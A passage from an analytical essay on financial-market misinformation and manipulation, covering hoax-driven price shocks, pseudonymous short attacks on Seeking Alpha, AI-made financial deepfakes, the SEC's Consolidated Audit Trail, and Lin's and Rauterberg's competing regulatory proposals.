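Cowen's prediction fits the Pentagon image fairly well. The fake attack in the image was much like the one in the AP tweet, and prices moved about a third as far. But the image came from less trusted accounts, which could explain the smaller move without any learning. The tariff headline fits his prediction badly, because a few words still moved the whole market within minutes, twelve years after the AP hoax.

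Traders had good reason to react, too. The SEC approved the bitcoin funds the day after the hoax, and Trump announced a 90-day pause on many of the tariffs two days after the false headline. The S&P 500 rose by 9.5% on the day of the pause, and traders who had learned to ignore sudden good news would have missed the gain. As long as most such reports are true, waiting for confirmation is expensive, so traders will sometimes act on false ones.

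### Slower attacks on single companies

Mitts studied misinformation that works over days. On Seeking Alpha, a website where investors publish their own analysis, some write under pseudonyms and urge readers to bet against a company. Mitts examined 1,720 of these attacks on mid-sized and large companies from 2010 to 2017. The share price typically fell and then rebounded sharply, and he estimated the total mispricing at over $20.1 billion.

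One target was Insulet, which makes insulin pumps. On 29 November 2016 an author called SkyTides alleged, among other things, that Insulet's chief executive had told employees to bribe doctors. The share price fell from $35.21 to $32.77, about 7%, but had more than recovered by 5 December. The day before the article appeared, someone had bought a large number of put options, which are contracts that gain value when a share price falls.

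The options trading followed a similar pattern across the sample. On the day an article appeared, put options were more popular than call options, which gain value when the price rises. Call options were more popular from the second to the fifth day afterwards. Someone who knew that an article was coming and that its effect would not last would trade this way. Mitts could not see who the traders were, but the only people who knew about the articles in advance were the authors, people they had told and possibly the website's editors. He also compared writing styles and found signs that authors who had lost credibility came back under new names.

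Investors can overreact to honest criticism, so a rebound does not prove that an article was false. Mitts tried to account for this by comparing the pseudonymous attacks with similar ones that authors had published under their real names. His results still conflict with those of *Fake News in Financial Markets* (2017), which found that false articles temporarily moved small companies' share prices but had little effect on those of large companies. This may be partly because Mitts studied hostile opinion pieces, which are harder to check than false statements of fact. That also makes them harder to prosecute, and a pseudonym makes it difficult to prove that the author intended to deceive.

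The $20.1 billion, less than $12 million per attack, is much smaller than the $136 billion that vanished after the AP tweet, but the AP loss lasted only a few minutes. Insulet's shares were underpriced for several days, which gave many more people time to sell at the wrong price. The damage can also continue after the share price recovers. Farmland Partners needed three years to win its lawsuit against a pseudonymous author and others who had bet on a fall in its shares before an attack appeared, according to *The Role of Accounting Information in an Era of Fake News*.

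The evidence that someone profits at other investors' expense is stronger for these slow attacks than for the market-wide shocks. The slow attacks depend on electronic publishing, as one would expect from Lin's theory, but not on markets that react in seconds.

### Financial deepfakes

In 2025 Lin extended his argument to what he calls financial deepfakes, which are convincing fake images, recordings, videos or documents about businesses and their executives. In *Artificial Intelligence, Misinformation, and Market Misconduct*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, he writes that AI lets people produce them easily and cheaply to move one stock or the whole market. He warns that they "could erode confidence in the integrity of the marketplace".

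The claim about cost is well founded. Ma and Wong (2025) note in *Financial markets are being subjected to misinformation* that anyone can now make a fake article or recording with a few keystrokes and use bots to spread it. Fakes have also become more convincing, but a convincing picture does not necessarily move prices much. The evidence that fakes have become more common is weaker. The Regulatory Review cites a 1,000% rise in deepfake incidents between 2022 and 2023, but that figure does not show how many involved a traded company or moved a price.

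The larger effects remain predictions. Bateman (2020), in *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media in the Financial System*, set out ten ways criminals might use the technology. Kuźnicka-Błaszkowska (2026), in *Deepfakes, financial stability, and EU regulation*, still described its power to cause market turmoil in minutes as a danger rather than something that had already happened. Of the four market hoaxes described above, the only one to use an AI-made image had the smallest effect. The other three needed only a short text and a source that traders trusted. Using AI does not create that trust, but it may help a hacker steal a trusted account, for instance by writing a more persuasive phishing email.

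AI may make more difference to the slower attacks, where authors must write whole articles that look like research. In a study of 125,475 articles from sites such as Seeking Alpha, 57% of the fake ones discussed accounting, compared with 88% of the genuine ones, according to the University of Colorado Boulder (2025). With a language model, an author can add plausible accounting detail with almost no effort. The model can also give each pseudonym its own style, which would make it harder to trace authors the way Mitts did.

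## What stands in regulators' way, and would Lin's proposals help?

In 2017, Lin gave three reasons to expect regulators to struggle with cybernetic manipulation. Regulators would have fewer resources than the manipulators, the schemes would be hard to detect, and laws written for human traders would be hard to enforce against machines.

### Resources

Whether regulators are outmatched depends on whom they are investigating. A federal agency can easily outspend a lone trader such as Sarao or Wang, but would find it harder to outspend a large trading firm. In 2013, Virtu alone spent more on communications and data processing than the SEC later expected a database of every US share order to cost per year.

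By 2025 Lin was concentrating on such firms. According to The Regulatory Review, he argues that they can afford to develop AI that evades detection, while regulators have outdated technology and limited budgets and lose experienced employees to the industry. *The SEC’s Enforcement Agenda Defined* (2026), a post by Outten & Golden, a law firm that represents whistleblowers, mentions a "recent and substantial reduction" in the agency's enforcement staff. A smaller staff can still catch manipulators if it has good enough data on what traders are doing.

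### Detection and the Consolidated Audit Trail

A manipulator can spread orders across several brokers and exchanges, each of which sees only part of the scheme. For decades the SEC reconstructed trades by sending brokers questionnaires called "blue sheets", after the colour of the paper. Separate electronic records later covered parts of the market, but combining them was slow and prone to error.

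On 26 May 2010, less than three weeks after the Flash Crash, the SEC proposed a single database, the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT). It took 14 years to build. The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) explains how it works. Brokers and exchanges report when an order for a share or a listed option begins, where it goes, and whether someone changes it, cancels it or trades with it. The CAT links these reports into one history for each order. It also gives each customer a code, so regulators can follow them from broker to broker.

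This is well suited to catching spoofers, whose records show large cancelled orders on one side of the market and completed trades on the other. Neither of the brokers that Wang allegedly used could see his whole scheme, but a search by customer code could link his activity at both. Outten & Golden writes that the SEC and the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees brokers, use the CAT to look for spoofing and front running.

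The same post seems to be wrong in describing this analysis as happening "in real time". The company that runs the CAT treats it as a historical record rather than a real-time system, according to Katten's *A Leaner CAT for 2026*, so it can help regulators reconstruct a crash but not stop one. It also leaves out futures, so it would not have recorded the orders for which prosecutors pursued Sarao and Coscia. This gap is a clear example of the divided jurisdiction that Lin named in 2014 as a weakness of financial regulation.

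Inexact clocks are a further difficulty for regulators. The SEC's latest plans would require firms to keep most of their clocks within 50 milliseconds of official time, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026). Two firms' clocks could then be up to 100 milliseconds apart, a long time in high-frequency trading. An exchange's own clock would still show the sequence of orders on that exchange, but an investigator comparing two firms' records might be unable to tell which firm acted first, which is what matters in a case of electronic front running.

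### Who pays for the database?

The CAT has taken in far more data and cost far more than the SEC expected. The 2016 plan allowed for about 14.6 trillion records a year, but the system took in 154 trillion events in 2024. The SEC had estimated running costs of about $55.8 million a year, but the budget was over $248 million for 2025 and is about $156 million for 2026. Some proposed savings would reduce what investigators can do. Katten describes plans to stop reprocessing data that arrives late and to remove one of regulators' tools for searching the records.

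The industry has fought in court over how to fund the Consolidated Audit Trail. Sidley's *Eleventh Circuit Vacates SEC’s 2023 Funding Order for the Consolidated Audit Trail* (2025) reports that in July 2025 a federal appeals court struck down the SEC's 2023 funding plan but left the database itself alone. The court's main objection was that the SEC had not properly justified letting exchanges pass their costs on to brokers. According to FindKnowDo's *SEC Adopts Two-Year Interim CAT Funding Model*, the replacement splits the database's cost for each trade equally among the exchange, the buyer's broker and the seller's broker.

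The SEC approved that plan in March 2026, and the trading firm Citadel Securities and the trade group American Securities Association promptly challenged it. SIFMA, another trade group, offered its support in its *Motion for Leave to File Brief of Amicus Curiae* (2026). A separate lawsuit in Texas disputes the SEC's authority to require the CAT at all.

On 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed to take over the CAT and fund it with money from Congress (Randall, 2026, *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs*). The 29 exchanges and associations that now govern it would lose that role, but they and the brokers would keep reporting much the same data. The public has until 25 January 2027 to comment. Legis1 lists Citadel, Nasdaq and SIFMA among the supporters of public funding, so the change might end the dispute over fees. It would also make detection more vulnerable to Lin's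 first obstacle, because the CAT would then depend on what Congress was willing to spend.

### Enforcement

Lin worried that existing laws would be ambiguous when regulators applied them to "smart machines". For spoofing, this has been less of a problem than he feared. Prosecutors convicted Coscia and the SEC sued Wang under existing laws, because in each case they could try to prove a person's intentions. The ambiguity is more serious for pinging and electronic front running, where lawyers disagree about whether the conduct is illegal, and for programs that learn to manipulate without anyone intending it. More staff and better data would not resolve the ambiguity in either case.

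### Would better brokers and exchanges help?

Lin's first proposal, made in 2017, is that policymakers adopt a principle of "intermediary integrity", since attempts at manipulation often begin with brokers, exchanges and other intermediaries. He divides the principle into private supervision, investor neutrality, enhanced security and fair access.

Private supervision means that these firms should watch for manipulation themselves. This could have worked well against Sarao, because his broker or the exchange could have noticed his constant cancellations years before his arrest. Wang's alleged method would have been harder to spot, because each of his brokers saw only half of it. Brokers and exchanges also have a conflict of interest, because they earn money from customers who trade a lot.

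Investor neutrality and fair access matter most for electronic front running. Even if an exchange offered every customer the same fast connection at the same price, a pension fund that trades only occasionally would have little reason to buy it, so high-frequency firms would probably keep their lead. Exchanges could go further and wait briefly before announcing each trade. In the earlier example, the fund's order for 4,000 shares would then reach the second exchange before the fast firm knew about the first 1,000. The delay would stop the scheme, but it would also prevent market makers from withdrawing their offers in time. If Fox and colleagues are right, spreads would widen at small investors' expense.

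### Would better cybersecurity help?

Lin's second proposal is for regulators and private firms to work together on cybersecurity, because private companies own much of the technology that links the market. Lin (2014) had already suggested a similar approach in *Comments on the Cybersecurity Roundtable*, a letter to the SEC. He recommended incentives as well as penalties to make firms improve their defences quickly, and more private regulation to complement the government's.

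Stronger security at JPMorgan might have kept Shalon's group from getting the bank's customers' contact details, but the group could still have run its pump-and-dump with a worse mailing list. Better security would have done even less to stop Coscia, who did not need to break into anything to place his orders. Some weak points are also outside the firms that financial regulators supervise, including the social media accounts that hackers took over to spread the AP and bitcoin hoaxes.

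Cybersecurity can also conflict with detection, because a database that records who placed every order is useful to investigators but attractive to hackers. Randall quotes Chris Iacovella, head of the American Securities Association, who called the CAT "a honeypot of sensitive investor information". The SEC has gradually removed Social Security numbers, names, addresses and birth years from it, and made the change permanent in January 2026. Regulators can still trace a customer's trading by code, but they have to ask brokers for the name. This seems a reasonable compromise, because it slows an investigation slightly but would give a thief who stole the database much less personal information.

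### Would index funds help?

In his third proposal, Lin advises ordinary investors to buy low-fee funds that track the whole market and to hold them for the long term, as the investors John Bogle and Warren Buffett have long recommended.

This protects well against short-lived shocks. Someone with $10,000 in an S&P 500 fund lost about $95 on paper during the AP hoax and got it back within minutes without doing anything. The type of fund can matter too. Lin recommends both exchange-traded funds and mutual funds, but exchange-traded funds trade all day, so a frightened investor could have sold at the bottom. An ordinary mutual fund handles the day's orders at a price calculated after the market closes, and by then the S&P 500 was up.

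Index funds also protect savers against attacks on single companies. When Insulet's shares fell by 7%, a fund with 0.1% of its money in the company would have lost 0.007%, or 70 cents for every $10,000 invested.

But the advice does nothing to prevent manipulation, and savers still lose money if a fast firm trades ahead of their fund. Indexing would also become less safe if everyone did it, because index funds don't research companies. When a false report pushes a share price down, the price recovers because some investors study the company and buy its shares.

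Lin admits that his advice to buy index funds is not original. He also gives a better reason to follow it than the risk of manipulation. Ordinary investors lose billions of dollars a year trying to beat the market, which would be a good argument for index funds even if nobody manipulated share prices.

### What changed in 2025

Lin's 2025 article in the *Ohio State Law Journal* focuses on AI. In his summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, he describes two risks to the financial system in phrases modelled on "too big to fail", the slogan of the 2008 financial crisis. Markets may become "too fast to stop", so that misinformation or misconduct does its damage before anyone can respond. They may also become "too opaque to understand", because a program that learns for itself can reach its goal in ways its owners cannot explain.

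Lin was already concerned about speed in his 2014 letter, where he warned that markets could become "Too Fast To Save" and "Too Linked To Fail". In "The New Market Manipulation", the second danger is opacity rather than connection.

Exchanges have some fast defences, such as the automatic halt that followed one of Craig's false tweets. A halt gives people time to check a story, but it also prevents investors from selling when they need to. Opacity is harder to deal with, though it is easy to exaggerate how much of the market it affects. The Regulatory Review cites an estimate that accounts using AI carry out over 60% of US share trades, but that figure probably includes many programs that follow fixed rules their owners fully understand.

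Lin kept his advice about index funds and his focus on intermediaries. Cybersecurity is no longer one of his three main recommendations, and penalties and leniency have replaced the four-part principle of intermediary integrity. He added financial deepfakes and the danger that hostile states will use AI to damage rival economies. None of the three recommendations is to slow trading down, which is surprising given how much he worries about speed. "Slow Down" was one of ten principles in the article he sent to the SEC in 2014.

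Lin's main new proposal is that the SEC and the Justice Department seek heavier penalties from brokers, asset managers and similar firms for misconduct involving AI, but be lenient with firms that tried to prevent it. He suggests a "culpability score" like the one in federal sentencing guidelines for companies. Aggravating factors would raise a firm's score and a strong compliance programme would lower it. If two brokers' programs spoofed the market in the same way, a broker that had tested its program carefully would pay less than one that had ignored warnings.

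Critics object that this kind of regulation by enforcement is unpredictable. Firms learn the rules only when someone breaks them, and two firms may receive different penalties for the same violation. Lin replies that regulators should also publish clear guidance.

The reply works well for unequal penalties, which are fair if they depend on how careful each firm was and both firms knew the terms beforehand. It works less well for uncertainty. Guidance specific enough for a firm to know which trading programs are acceptable would be close to a set of rules, and regulators would have to keep revising it as the technology changed. Lin prefers case-by-case enforcement partly because he thinks rules cannot keep up with such changes.

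A more basic problem is that a penalty requires a violation. Lin points out that securities law was designed for people with "discernable bad intentions". If a program learns to manipulate a benchmark and nobody at the firm intended it, there may be no violation to penalise, however high the maximum fine.

Lin also wants regulators to update older tools, including stress tests, which examine whether a financial institution could survive an economic shock. The new tests would show how firms react to false data created by AI. For example, a regulator could feed a firm's trading programs an invented report of an explosion and see whether they sell. This is one of his more practical ideas, but testing firms one at a time would miss much of the danger. In the AP hoax, many programs probably sold because prices were already falling, so a realistic test would have to include several firms' programs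 in the same simulated market.

### Changing the law on intent

In December 2023 Senator Mark Warner introduced the Financial Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction (FAIRR) Act, which dealt with intent directly. The bill would have told a council of US financial regulators to study the dangers of AI and report to Congress on gaps in their powers. Rauterberg, whose research on benchmark manipulation partly inspired the bill, thinks its liability provision was the most interesting. Under that provision, anyone who deployed an AI system that broke securities law would have been liable, whatever they intended, unless they had taken "reasonable steps" to prevent it.

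Rauterberg regards this as close to a negligence standard, under which people are liable for harm that they carelessly allow. Under the bill, a firm whose program had learned to distort a benchmark would have escaped liability only by showing that it had taken precautions, such as testing the program in a simulated market or limiting how much it could trade while the benchmark was being calculated. Showing that nobody wanted the program to distort the benchmark would not have been enough. Lin's proposal also rewards precautions, but only by reducing the penalty after a regulator has proved a violation. Under the FAIRR Act, precautions would have determined whether there was a violation at all, which fits the problem of learning programs much better.

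The bill would still have left uncertainty, because courts would have had to decide which steps were reasonable for a technology that keeps changing. It lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025, and the usual intent requirement still applies.

Rauterberg would go further than changing who is liable. He expects AI to operate too fast and on too large a scale for regulators to handle misconduct case by case. He therefore favours rules set in advance and milder sanctions that do not require proof of malice. He also wants regulators to focus more on how well the market works than on what traders intended. This is nearly the opposite of Lin's preference for regulation by enforcement.

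Rauterberg's approach is more promising for programs that learn. For example, a limit on trading near the close would make it harder to distort a closing price, whether or not anyone meant to. But it would also restrict honest investors with good reasons to trade then, and a program designed only to maximise profit might learn to trade just within the limit. Punishment would still be necessary for people like Coscia, who knew what they were doing.

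The two approaches can also work together, because Lin's stress tests take place before any harm is done. If Congress revived the reasonable-steps standard, a firm that had failed a stress test and kept using the same program would find it very hard to argue that it had been careful.
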